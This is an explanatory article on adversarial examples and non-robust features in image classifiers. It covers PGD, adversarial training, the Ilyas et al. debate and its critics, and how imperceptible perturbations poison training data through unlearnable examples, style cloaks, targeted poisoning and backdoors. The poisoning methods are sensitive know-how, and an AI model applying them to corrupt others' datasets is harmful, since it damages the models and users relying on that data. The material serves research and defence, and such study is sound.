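# Non-robust features and imperceptible manipulation of training data

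## Images, classifiers and small changes to training data

Imperceptible manipulation of training data means altering images, by amounts that people do not notice, to change what a machine-learning model learns from them. This is possible because image models rely in part on patterns that people cannot see. Researchers call these patterns non-robust features when a slight change to the image can reverse what they indicate. An artist or a social media company might alter pictures in this way to spoil them for anyone who trains on them without permission. An attacker might do it to plant a fault in a dataset that many people will download. Both practices grew out of research on small changes that make an already trained model misread a picture, and most of their tools come from that research.

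### Images, classifiers and accuracy

A computer stores an image as an array of numbers. A colour image 32 pixels wide and 32 pixels high takes 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, each between 0 and 255. An image classifier is a function that takes such an array and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "frog" or "truck". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters.

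Training sets the network's parameters. The trainer collects images with their correct labels and chooses a loss, a formula that gives a large number when the network assigns the correct label a low probability and a number near zero when it assigns that label a probability close to 1. Gradient descent then lowers the loss in small steps. At each step the computer takes a batch of images, calculates how the loss on them would change if each parameter increased slightly (the list of these slopes is the gradient), and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The procedure does not favour one pattern over another as long as the loss falls. If a faint texture predicts "frog" as well as a frog's shape does, the network may use either or both.

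A classifier needs to work on images it has never seen, so researchers keep some test images out of training and measure accuracy on those. Accuracy on the training images is usually fairly close to accuracy on clean (unaltered) test images, but manipulated training data can create a large gap. In *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021) trained ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer network, on images they had altered. The network labelled 99.99% of the altered training images correctly, but only 6.25% of the clean test images. When trained on unaltered images, the same network labelled 94.56% of the clean test images correctly.

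Those pictures came from CIFAR-10, the small dataset on which researchers test most ideas in this field. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, all 32 by 32 pixels and spread evenly over ten classes, six of animals and four of vehicles. Random guessing would get 10% right, so the network's score of 6.25% shows that it had learned something incorrect rather than nothing.

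ImageNet is the larger and more realistic test. The full collection has over 14 million pictures, but papers that report results "on ImageNet" nearly always mean the subset that its organisers chose for an annual recognition challenge. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, put that subset at 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images in 1,000 classes. The organisers gathered candidates by querying image search engines in English and several other languages, and paid online workers to vote on whether each picture showed the intended object. When they checked 1,500 of the challenge's test images by hand, they found five wrong labels. The checking was careful, but the pictures came from the open web, where anybody can post, and the workers judged labels by eye, so they would not have caught a change too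 small to see.

### Adversarial examples and the budget ε

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took a picture that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change to its pixels that would make the network misclassify it. For every network they studied and every picture they tried, they found a change that was hard to see. They altered a set of unrelated pictures so that AlexNet, the network that had won the 2012 ImageNet challenge, classified them all as "ostrich".

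Adversarial changes fool a classifier because of their pattern, not their size. In a test on handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1, random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the images hardly readable to a person, but the classifier still got 51% of them right. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced its accuracy to zero. These changes are a particular combination of small increases and decreases across all the pixels, which random noise almost never produces. Simple linear classifiers have the same weakness as deep networks, as *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) points out. The definition of an adversarial example has hardly changed since. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still defines it as a natural-looking input, made by a small, deliberate change to a real one, that causes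 the network to give a wrong output.

The perturbation budget, written ε, is the most that any one pixel value may change, and papers usually give it as a fraction of 255. At ε = 8/255, a value of 100 may end up anywhere from 92 to 108, a change of up to about 3% of the full range in either direction. Fowl and colleagues treat 8/255 as standard practice on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. If δ is the array of changes, the limit is ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, where the ℓ∞ norm is the size of the largest single change in the array. Because the limit applies to each value separately, all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can change at once. Some researchers use the ℓ2 norm instead, which limits the total size of the change and lets a few pixels change a lot.

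A budget is a convention for comparing experiments and does not guarantee that the change is invisible. If the budget is large enough, the idea of an adversarial example stops making sense. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) note in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that anyone who may change each pixel by more than half its range can turn every picture the same flat grey, so no classifier could do better than guessing.

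### Projected gradient descent

The usual way to find a damaging change within the budget is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It works like training with the roles swapped: the parameters stay fixed, and the computer adjusts the pixels so as to raise the loss. One step looks like this:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x,\varepsilon}\left(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

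Here x is the original image, xᵗ is the altered image after t steps, y is the correct label, θ stands for the parameters and L for the loss. The gradient ∇ₓL gives the direction in which changing each pixel value increases the loss, and how steeply. The sign function keeps only the direction, so every value moves up or down by the same step α. The projection Π then limits each pixel to within ε of its original value. Suppose ε is 8 and α is 2 on the 0–255 scale, and a pixel value that was originally 100 has reached 107. If a larger value would still increase the loss, the step takes it to 109 and the projection sets it back to 108.

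Changing the plus sign to a minus makes the same loop lower the loss. If the attacker also replaces y with a wrong label, such as "ostrich", PGD changes the picture to make the classifier more likely to choose that label, not just less likely to choose the right one.

There is no proof that PGD finds the worst available change, but experiments suggest that it comes close. Mądry and colleagues took five images each from CIFAR-10 and a set of handwritten digits, started PGD from 100,000 random points within the budget around each image, and found that the final losses were tightly clustered, with no outliers. They conjecture that no attack relying only on gradients will do much better, but allow that isolated worse changes may exist.

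### Adversarial training

The same group turned the attack into a training method. Ordinary training looks for parameters that make the average loss small. Adversarial training looks for parameters that make the average loss small even after an attacker has done the worst the budget permits:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

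In practice, the computer approximates the inner maximum by running a few steps of PGD on each batch of images, then takes an ordinary training step on the perturbed batch. Each training step changes the network, so the perturbations change too.

Adversarial training makes a network much more robust but substantially lowers its clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, a network that reached 95.2% clean accuracy with ordinary training reached 87.3% with adversarial training, and kept 45.8% when Mądry and colleagues attacked it with 20 steps of PGD. The drop in clean accuracy is larger on ImageNet, where Fowl and colleagues cite a fall from 76.13% to 47.91% for ResNet-50, a common network.

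Later models do better but have not closed the gap. *Auto-ART* (2026) draws ten models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard, with accuracies between 43.21% and 70.69% under attack at the same budget. The models in *VanillaBench* (2026), a different selection, score between 27% and 64% under attack and between 82% and 94% on clean images, and they are still less accurate on clean images than ordinary models of the same architecture. More data and larger models improve robustness, but *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes a plateau near 90%, partly because some images altered within the budget also fool people. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) describes the problem as still unsolved even on CIFAR-10, a toy dataset by present standards.

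### Why a change made on one model works on another

PGD needs the gradient of a particular network, and an attacker often has no access to the target network. The attacker then usually computes the perturbation on a network of their own, called a surrogate, and hopes that it transfers. Early on, Szegedy and colleagues found that adversarial digits made on one small network caused an error rate of 20.3% on another with half as many units in each hidden layer, and 6.6% in the opposite direction. Stronger random noise caused no errors on either network, so the perturbations do transfer, but only partially, and transfer can work better in one direction than the other. Adversarial examples also transferred to networks whose training sets had no images in common with the surrogate's.

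The leading explanation, from *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019), is that networks trained on similar data learn similar non-robust features, so a change that reverses those features for one network reverses them for the others. Consistent with this, the choice of surrogate matters. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues kept 50.0% accuracy when they ran seven-step PGD on the network itself, 64.2% when they ran it on an independently trained copy, and 86.0%, almost its clean accuracy, when they ran it on a copy trained only on natural images.

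According to *Defense That Attacks* (2025), perturbations made with ordinary surrogate models transfer well between closely related networks, such as a smaller and a larger version of one design, while those made with adversarially trained surrogates transfer more widely. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) found that one attack transferred best between detectors with the same underlying network, and another between detectors that shared pretraining and training data. It also cautions that a perturbation may fail on a model because the surrogate was a poor match, so the failure alone is not evidence that the model is robust.

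### Changing the training data instead of the input

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed to make a trained model give a wrong answer, without altering the model's parameters. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, call this evasion and distinguish it from data poisoning, in which somebody adds altered material to the training set so that the trained model is itself faulty. A poisoned model may misclassify an image that nobody has altered.

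Poisoning is harder to solve exactly than a test-time attack. To find the most harmful training images, the poisoner would have to know which network a full training run would produce for each possible change, and Fowl and colleagues consider a direct solution intractable. They also assume that the poisoner does not know the victim's architecture, starting parameters or training routine. Often the victim's model does not exist yet. The poisoner therefore works on a surrogate and depends on transfer even more than a test-time attacker does.

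In one shortcut, Fowl and colleagues run PGD against an already trained surrogate and add the resulting adversarial examples, called adversarial poisons, to the training set with their original, correct labels. Adversarial training also uses correctly labelled adversarial examples, but it recomputes the perturbations against the current network throughout training, so the network has to classify correctly everything within the perturbation budget around each image. A poisoned image has one fixed perturbation, so the network only has to fit that version.

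### Four questions about a manipulated dataset

The person altering the images may be their owner, who wants to spoil them for unauthorised training, or an outsider who wants to harm somebody else's model. Papers tend to use the language of attack for both. Fowl and colleagues write of a "poisoner" and a "victim", where the poisoner is a social media company that alters its users' photographs before displaying them, to protect the users' privacy and keep a commercial advantage. "Owner" here means whoever controls the release of the images, since the company did not take the photographs.

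People who alter training images differ in how much of the data they control. A company that releases a whole dataset can alter every image in it. An outsider who slips pictures into a scraped collection controls only a small part, and the model still learns from the rest. A person who wants to keep their face out of a recognition system controls a tiny share of the dataset but perhaps every picture in one class. Fowl and colleagues tested that case separately, altering only the photographs of the people they meant to protect.

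Attacks on training data differ in their goals. An availability attack lowers a model's accuracy overall, while targeted poisoning changes its answer only on chosen inputs. A backdoor is behaviour that the model learns from poisoned data and shows only when an input contains a chosen trigger, such as a small pattern in the corner of a picture. The trainer can detect an availability attack by measuring accuracy on clean images, but targeted poisoning and backdoors can leave that accuracy almost unchanged.

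Zhao and colleagues sort attacks by whether they change the labels, the images or both. In clean-label poisoning, every altered image keeps a label that a person would agree with, so someone who checks the labels by eye will find nothing to correct. For example, if somebody perturbs a photograph of a dog until a network classifies it as a cat, and then files it under "dog", the label is correct and the poisoning is clean-label, even though the patterns a network detects in it may be mostly cat-like.

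The main kinds of manipulation are unlearnable examples and style cloaks. An unlearnable example is a training image that its owner has perturbed so that models trained on it do badly on clean images. A style cloak is a perturbation that changes how an image generator's encoder represents an artwork's style.

| Kind | Who alters the images | Share they control | What they want | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
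| Unlearnable examples | Owner | The whole dataset, or all images of one person or class | Low accuracy on clean images | Correct |
| Style cloaks | Artist | Their own works | A generator that cannot copy their style | Correct |
| Targeted poisoning | Outsider | Usually small | A wrong answer on chosen inputs | Correct in the clean-label form |
| Backdoors | Outsider | Usually small | Hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off | Often changed along with the image |

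The same file can fall into more than one category, depending on who distributes it and why. If a photographer perturbs her pictures and posts them on her own site, they are unlearnable examples. If a stranger uploads the same files to a shared dataset to ruin other people's models, the upload is an availability attack by an outsider. Because the pixels are identical, any method that finds or removes the perturbation in one case will also do so in the other.

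## Non-robust features and the evidence that models use them

A perturbation of 8/255 can change what a network learns only if the network learns from patterns that faint. Ilyas and colleagues argue that networks do learn from such patterns, and that an adversarial example fools a network because the perturbation weakens the faint patterns of one class and adds those of another. Other researchers have disputed what the paper's experiments show and whether such patterns should be called features.

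### Definitions

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that takes an image and returns a number. One feature might measure how furry the picture looks, and another how strongly a certain fine texture is present. They rescale every feature to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data, because otherwise a feature could seem stronger just because its numbers were larger. To keep the formulas simple, they use two classes, such as cats and dogs, with labels y = +1 and y = −1.

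A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\,y \cdot f(x)\,\right] \ge \rho$$

The product y·f(x) is positive when the feature has the same sign as the label, so a high average means the feature usually predicts the right class. Because of the rescaling, the average cannot exceed 1.

A useful feature is γ-robustly useful, for some γ above zero, if

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\,\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\,\right] \ge \gamma$$

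Here Δ(x) is the set of permitted perturbations of x, and the infimum is the lowest value an attacker can reach with any of them. The feature must still indicate the right class on average after the attacker has applied the worst permitted perturbation to every image.

A useful, non-robust feature is ρ-useful for some ρ clearly above zero, but not γ-robustly useful for any γ of zero or more. An attacker who changes inputs within the allowed budget can make the feature's average correlation with the correct label negative, so on average it points to the wrong class.

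In this framework, a classifier takes a weighted sum of its features, and the sign of the sum gives the label. Ordinary training sets the weights by usefulness alone. Under adversarial training, a feature that the attacker can reverse raises the loss, so its weight shrinks.

### A toy case

A pattern can be both nearly invisible and highly predictive. Suppose a simulated image has 3,072 coordinates, the same number of values as a CIFAR-10 image. Each coordinate equals 0.036 times the label, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The sign of any one coordinate matches the label only 51.4% of the time.

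The sum of all the coordinates, by contrast, predicts the label well. The signals add up to 3,072 × 0.036 ≈ 110.6 times the label, but the noise partly cancels, so its standard deviation grows only to √3,072 ≈ 55.4. The sum has the wrong sign only when the noise goes two standard deviations in the wrong direction, so it classifies 97.7% of images correctly. After rescaling, it is a ρ-useful feature with ρ of about 0.89.

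An attacker who shifts every coordinate by 0.072 against the label changes the average signal from 0.036 times the label to −0.036 times the label. The shift is about a fourteenth of the noise in each coordinate. The sum is then right 2.3% of the time and its usefulness is −0.89, so it is a non-robust feature at this budget. With a budget of 0.018, the sum would still be right 84% of the time and would count as robust, so whether a feature is robust depends on the budget.

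One more coordinate, equal to 2 times the label plus the same noise, can represent a cat's ears. On its own, it classifies 97.7% of images correctly, and a shift of 0.072 lowers that only to 97.3%. A classifier that weights every coordinate by the strength of its signal gets 99.8% of clean images right, because the faint coordinates add information to the ears, but the same shift cuts its accuracy to 48%. A classifier that ignores the faint coordinates loses about two points of clean accuracy but keeps 97.3% under attack. Adversarially trained networks make a similar tradeoff, which is one explanation for their lower accuracy on clean images.

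The result also depends on which norm limits the attacker. Under the ℓ2 norm, shifting all 3,072 faint coordinates by 0.072 is a change of size 4.0, the same as moving the ears coordinate from 2 to −2, so neither feature is more robust than the other. Ilyas and colleagues make this point more generally. They call adversarial examples a "fundamentally human phenomenon" because people decide which changes count as small, and the features that predict labels in the data need not be robust to those changes.

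They also prove some results for the ℓ2 norm, in a setting where each class is a cloud of normally distributed points. A cloud may be narrow in some directions, and the classifier treats a short step in those directions as a large change. For a fixed total variance, the attacker gains least when the clouds are equally wide in all directions. Robust training learns the same class centres as ordinary training, but it treats the narrow directions as wider than they are, so it relies on them less.

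### Filtering a dataset through a robust network

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether the vulnerability comes from the data by trying to strip the non-robust features out of CIFAR-10 and then training a network on the remainder with standard training. Nobody can list the features in a photograph, so they used an adversarially trained ResNet-50 as a filter. They defined its features as the outputs of its second-to-last layer, which the last layer combines to choose a class.

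Suppose the training image is a frog. The computer picks another training image at random, say a truck, and adjusts its pixels over 1,000 steps until the robust network's second-to-last layer gives nearly the same outputs as it gave for the frog. It then labels the new picture "frog". The pixel changes are not limited to a small size, and the picture ends up looking something like a frog. Features that the robust network does not respond to should stay as they were in the truck picture. Since the computer chose the truck without regard to the label, these features cannot help a network to recognise frogs.

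As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network as the filter. The resulting pictures still look mostly like the random starting image. The table gives accuracy on the real CIFAR-10 test images, clean and under attack. Attack budgets are in the ℓ2 norm, with pixel values from 0 to 1. A change of size 0.5 spread evenly over an image moves each value by about 2.3 on the 0–255 scale.

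| Training method and data | Clean | Attacked, ε = 0.25 | Attacked, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary training, images filtered through the robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary training, images filtered through an ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

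A network trained in the ordinary way thus became moderately robust when only its training data changed. The control shows that the filtering procedure alone does not produce this robustness. Ilyas and colleagues also attacked the network trained on the robustified images with up to 2,500 steps of PGD and with a different loss function, and its accuracy under attack levelled off at about 48% for a budget of 0.25.

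Harder tests have since found much less robustness. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, rebuilt the robustified set and tested a network trained on it with AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, limiting changes to 4/255 per pixel value. The network classified 12.37% of the attacked images correctly, and only 4.27% when it was trained without random flips and shifts of the images. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment and measured 42.2% accuracy at 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained network at 8/255.

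Crawford and colleagues think that the non-robust features came back during training. They took the network trained on the robustified images and used it to filter images in the same way. The resulting images looked like the random starting images, much as they do when filtered through an ordinary network. Their explanation is that robust features are partly built out of non-robust ones, which a network can still learn from robustified images. The original experiment still shows that changing the data alone can make a network more robust at small perturbation budgets. It does not follow that the data fully determine how robust a network is, and the original team, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), say in *Discussion and Author Responses* that they never meant to claim this.

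### Learning from images that look mislabelled

The other main experiment does the opposite and tries to build a training set in which a network can learn something true only from the non-robust features.

1. Train an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. Choose a target class for each training image. In one version the target is random. In the other it is always the next class in the list, so that every cat gets the target "deer" and every dog the target "frog".
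3. Run PGD for 100 steps, with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, to make the ordinary network assign the image to its target class.
4. File the perturbed image under the target class. (Keeping the original label instead would make it an adversarial poison.)
5. Train a new network on these images and test it on clean images with their true labels.

To a person, the new training set looks like CIFAR-10 with the labels scrambled. Ilyas and colleagues still found that networks trained on the random-label set classified 63.3% of clean test images correctly, and networks trained on the next-class set 43.7%. Normal training gives 95.3%, and guessing gives 10%. On Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of the ImageNet classes into nine broad ones such as "dog" and "insect", the scores were 87.9% and 64.4%, against 96.6% after normal training. On a separately collected CIFAR-10 test set, networks trained on the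 random-label set scored 55% and those trained on the next-class set 44%.

The next-class set is the stricter test because its visible content is misleading. A network that learns the visible shapes will associate cat shapes with "deer" and get clean cats wrong, while one that learns the faint patterns PGD added will associate deer-like patterns with "deer" and get clean deer right. The trained network gave the true label for 43.7% of the clean test images and the next label in the list for 16.2%, so it relied more on the faint patterns. When Ilyas and colleagues built the set with an adversarially trained network instead, the new network gave the true label for 5.8% and the next label for 65.5%. At this budget PGD can hardly change a robust network's answer, so it adds few useful patterns to the images and the new network learns the visible shapes.

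Other groups get the same effect, but its size varies a lot. Crawford and colleagues measured 62.0% for random labels and 33.4% for next-class labels. Nakkiran's *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (2019) repeated the next-class version, limiting the change to each pixel value to 8/255. The network gave the true label for 23.7% of clean images and the next label for 40.4%, so the visible content influenced it more. Networks can clearly learn from the faint patterns even when visible ones contradict them, but which they rely on more depends on how the experimenter makes the perturbations.

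Ilyas and colleagues also used these experiments to test their explanation of transfer. If shared non-robust features cause transfer, the networks that a set of adversarial examples fools most often should also learn best from it. They trained five different architectures on next-class images made with a ResNet-50. The architectures that reached higher accuracy on clean images were also fooled more often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples. Five architectures are a small sample, but the same pattern appeared when they counted only the attacks that produced the intended wrong label.

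### The argument

The case that adversarial examples come from features of the data has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Natural images contain useful, non-robust features.
2. Networks rely on these features after ordinary training.
3. The perturbations that PGD finds work by changing these features.
4. Therefore adversarial examples will not go away just because researchers fix faults in their models, such as overfitting.

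Engstrom and colleagues point out that the relabelling experiment would have failed if adversarial examples were bugs, as the rival view holds. On that view, a network might be oversensitive to some direction in pixel space that has nothing to do with the classes, and PGD would exploit it. A network trained on such perturbations would learn to use a direction that does not vary with the class in natural images, so it would do no better than chance on clean ones. The same would happen if the perturbations were shortcuts, patterns that predict the label in the training set but not in clean data.

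Most of the early criticism appeared in August 2019 in the journal *Distill*, which published comments on the paper with the authors' replies. Critics have raised a serious objection to each premise, either there or later.

### Leakage and loose definitions

The relabelling experiment is evidence for useful non-robust features only if the network could not have learned from anything else in the perturbed images. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, suspected that PGD also adds small amounts of the robust features. Engstrom and colleagues explain how this could happen with a single feature that equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. A perturbation of 0.1 cannot reverse it, so it is robust. If labels are assigned at random and each image is moved by 0.1 towards its new label, the images labelled "cat" include real cats at 1.1 and dogs at −0.9, for an average of 0.1. The images labelled "dog"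 average −0.1. A network can learn from this small difference that higher values mean "cat", which is also true of clean images.

To measure the effect, Goh took ten linear features from a robust model, checked by calculation that they were robust, and trained a linear classifier on those alone. When trained on the random-label set, the classifier reached 23.5% accuracy on clean images, well above the 10% expected from guessing. He compares this with a total of 88%, which matches the Restricted ImageNet figure. The CIFAR-10 total is 63.3%, so leakage may explain a larger share of the result than his comparison suggests. He calls his estimate a weak lower bound because a more complex model might find more leakage.

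On the next-class set the same classifier reached 6.81%, which is worse than guessing. This is expected from the cat-and-dog example, since every cat is now labeled "dog" and has a value of 0.9, which a change of 0.1 is too small to reverse. Goh accepts that non-robust features plausibly account for most of the accuracy that networks reach after training on this set. The random-label figure of 63.3%, though more striking, is therefore weaker evidence that models use non-robust features.

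Another criticism is that the definition counts some features as useful and non-robust even when their non-robust part carries no information about the label. Suppose one corner pixel is the same mid-grey in every natural image, and a feature adds a robust measure of cat ears to a thousand times the difference between that pixel and mid-grey. On natural images the second term is always zero, so the feature predicts the label exactly as well as the ears do. An attacker can still reverse it with a tiny change to the pixel, so it counts as useful and non-robust, even though all its information about the label comes from the ears. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) describes contaminated features of this kind. Nakkiran goes further and calls the definition vacuous, because under it every dataset has non-robust features and every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart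 that agrees with it on all the data.

Ilyas and colleagues concede that their definition is too broad and defend their claim with the experiment. If networks relied on contaminated features, PGD would change only the corner pixel and leave the ears alone. A network trained on the next-class set could then learn that cat ears mean "deer", which is false, or that a change in the corner pixel means "deer", which doesn't help on clean images because the pixel never changes there. Neither association would produce the observed 43.7% accuracy. Their argument holds against this construction, but the field still has no definition that captures exactly what the experiment detects.

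Some evidence for these features does not depend on PGD. In another *Distill* comment, Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer showed that networks can learn to classify images from only their high-frequency component, the finest detail, which looks meaningless to people.

### Entanglement and other ways of training

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, propose that many non-robust features respond to small parts of meaningful patterns, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, rather than to quirks of a dataset unrelated to the objects pictured. To test this, they trained networks on the two kinds of relabelled images, from which the networks should learn only non-robust features. They then tested these networks on images filtered through robust networks, where only robust features should be useful. If the two kinds of feature were unrelated, the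 networks should have done no better than chance.

The networks beat chance, though sometimes only slightly. On CIFAR-10, where chance is 10%, the random-label networks scored between 21% and 23%, and the next-class networks, whose scores leakage does not explain, between 11% and 14%. On a set of nine ImageNet categories, where chance is about 11%, the next-class networks scored between 22% and 25%. The CIFAR-10 figures alone would be weak evidence, but the ImageNet figures are more convincing. Springer and colleagues do not dispute that networks use non-robust features. Their results suggest that "robust" and "non-robust" are often two aspects of one pattern in the image, which fits the later finding that brittle features reappear in robustified datasets.

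Li and colleagues dispute the idea that networks in general rely on non-robust features. The earlier experiments all used supervised learning, in which the network trains on labelled images. Li and colleagues tried three methods that train networks on images without labels. Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar outputs for two altered versions of the same picture. Masked image modelling trains it to fill in hidden parts of a picture, and diffusion training trains it to remove noise from a picture. They made a non-robust dataset with a supervised network, trained a new network on it by each method, and fitted a simple linear classifier to the outputs. They divided each classifier's score by the score that the same method achieved with unaltered images.

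For each dataset, Li and colleagues report the worst ratio over all four methods. On CIFAR-10 it was 0.307 for non-robust features and 0.791 for robust ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small pictures in 200 classes, it was 0.134 and 0.672, although supervised learning alone reached 0.645 with the non-robust features. Adversarial examples likewise transferred well between three architectures trained on labels, but poorly between training methods, even when the architecture was the same. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are not really features, because a real feature, of the sort that people use, should help whatever the training method.

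Whether one accepts that conclusion depends on how one defines a feature. By the definition above, a feature only has to predict the label in natural data. Networks trained on the patterns from the supervised network classify clean images, so those patterns qualify. Networks trained by other methods also have their own non-robust features. When Li and colleagues made the dataset with a contrastive network instead, contrastive learning on it reached 60.0% accuracy and supervised learning only 18.7%. Their results do count against the idea that every model picks up the same hidden patterns. They also matter to anyone who alters training data, since a perturbation computed on a supervised surrogate may do little to a model trained without labels.

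### Adversarial examples that are only bugs

Nakkiran showed that some perturbations carry no useful features. He changed PGD so that each step pushed one ResNet-18 towards the wrong label while keeping ten others, trained from different starting parameters, on the right one. At 8/255 these perturbations fooled the first network 98.6% of the time, nearly as often as ordinary PGD. They produced the intended wrong label on a newly trained network 0.8% of the time, against 52.1% for ordinary PGD. When he used them to build a next-class training set, the new network gave the true label for 2.5% of clean images and the next label in the list for 75.9%, which shows that it had learned to match the visible shapes to the wrong labels and had learned nothing useful from the perturbations.

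He also built a dataset with no faint patterns for a model to exploit. Every image is all black or all white, with a little noise on each pixel, and 10% of the labels are wrong. On a scale where black is −1 and white is +1, a classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 in every pixel. He trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of them, including the wrong labels. Pixel changes of 0.01 then changed its answer on almost every test image. This weakness came from memorising the mislabelled images, and the network would have been robust if training had stopped after one pass through the data.

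Both results show that adversarial examples can be bugs, and Engstrom and colleagues agree. They reply that they claimed only that many adversarial examples, not all, come from useful features, which is enough to conclude that better training alone will not remove them. They add that Nakkiran's perturbations do not transfer between models, and that models do not learn useful features from them, as their account of transfer predicts. When they added his dataset to their graph of the five architectures, it lay close to the line.

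Nakkiran's result also helps answer an objection in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019), which suggests that the relabelling experiment works by distillation. On this account, the labels record the first network's predictions, and the second network learns to copy them. Engstrom and colleagues reply that the effect appears across different architectures, so the second network cannot be copying the first network's parameters. It could be copying the features, but that is their own hypothesis. Nakkiran's images are also labelled with the first network's predictions, yet a network trained on them learned nothing useful for clean images. Copying those predictions is evidently not enough, and the perturbations must also contain patterns that hold in clean images.

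Crawford and colleagues measure how common each kind is in an ordinary attack, using a method that builds on Nakkiran's. They train four more copies of the attacked network from different starting parameters and compare the copies' average output on an image before and after the attack. If the average output barely changes, the perturbation exploits a fault of one particular network, and they call it an adversarial bug. If it changes as much as it would between two clean images from the two classes concerned, the perturbation has changed features that all the networks share. They score each perturbation on this scale, with bugs near 0 and full changes of class near 1.

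Against an ordinary ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the share of successful adversarial examples that were bugs (a score below 0.10) fell from 64.3% at a budget of 1/255 to 39.6% at 3/255, 14.5% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. Bugs need only tiny changes, and once the budget is large enough for PGD to alter the shared features, it nearly always does so. The adversarially trained network had a higher share of bugs at the larger budgets, 36.6% at 8/255 and 3.5% at 32/255, because its shared features are harder to alter.

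Two further tests support the distinction. Crawford and colleagues slightly cropped, rotated and recoloured adversarial images, in the same random ways as during training. Images from ordinary PGD kept their wrong label 95.1% of the time, while images made by Nakkiran's method went back to their correct label 85.7% of the time. They also trained a network with sharpness-aware minimisation, a method that keeps the loss low even when the parameters change slightly. At 1/255 the share of bugs fell from 64.3% to 27.8%, but the smallest perturbation that could alter the shared features stayed at an average ℓ2 size of 0.38, compared with 1.61 for an adversarially trained network. Better training methods can apparently remove bugs without changing the non-robust features.

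The method assumes that copies of a network trained from different starting points learn the same features. This is reasonable for convolutional networks such as ResNets, but Crawford and colleagues warn that it may not hold for other architectures and datasets. They also expect no sharp boundary between bugs and features. Their evidence comes from CIFAR-10 and a dataset of photographed house numbers. Within those limits, it suggests that a perturbation PGD computes on an ordinary network at the usual budget of 8/255 consists mainly of patterns that other networks trained on the same data would also respond to.

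## What "imperceptible" means

In a paper, "imperceptible" may mean that a perturbation stays within a numerical budget, that people do not notice it, or that software cannot detect it. Each claim needs its own evidence. Anyone who has the original picture can check the budget by subtracting it from the altered one. Testing whether people notice the change takes an experiment with viewers, and the result varies with the picture, the screen and the instructions. A program may still easily detect a pattern that is too faint for people to see.

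Writers often move from the claim that a changed picture looks the same as the original to the claim that it lies within a set distance of it. *Adversarial Attacks for Good*, a survey of protective perturbations by Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), describes an adversarial example as a picture that "looks identical" to the original. But its formal condition for keeping a protected picture useful to people only requires the picture's distance from the original to be at most ε.

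Some perturbations satisfy both claims. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) discuss a well-known picture of a panda that a network classifies as a gibbon. The perturbation is smaller than 1/255, so an ordinary 8-bit image file cannot store it. They also point out that the definition of an adversarial example does not require invisibility.

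### Why 8/255 became the usual budget

The 8/255 convention seems to come more from precedent than from any measurement of human vision. Mądry and colleagues used it on CIFAR-10, and later researchers kept it so they could compare results. It is also a convenient compromise, since attacks of this size are strong and the pictures still look much like the originals.

*On the Robustness of Human Pose Estimation* (2019) is one study that seems to support the choice. In it, 36 people compared 31 pairs of original and perturbed images side by side and rated each difference as 1 (imperceptible), 2 (perceptible but not annoying) or 3 (annoying). The average rating stayed below 2 for budgets up to 8/255 and rose above 2.5 at 16/255 and 32/255. However, most viewers could have seen the noise even when the average was below 2. For example, if three in four viewers saw a difference that didn't annoy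 them and the fourth saw none, the average would be 1.75.

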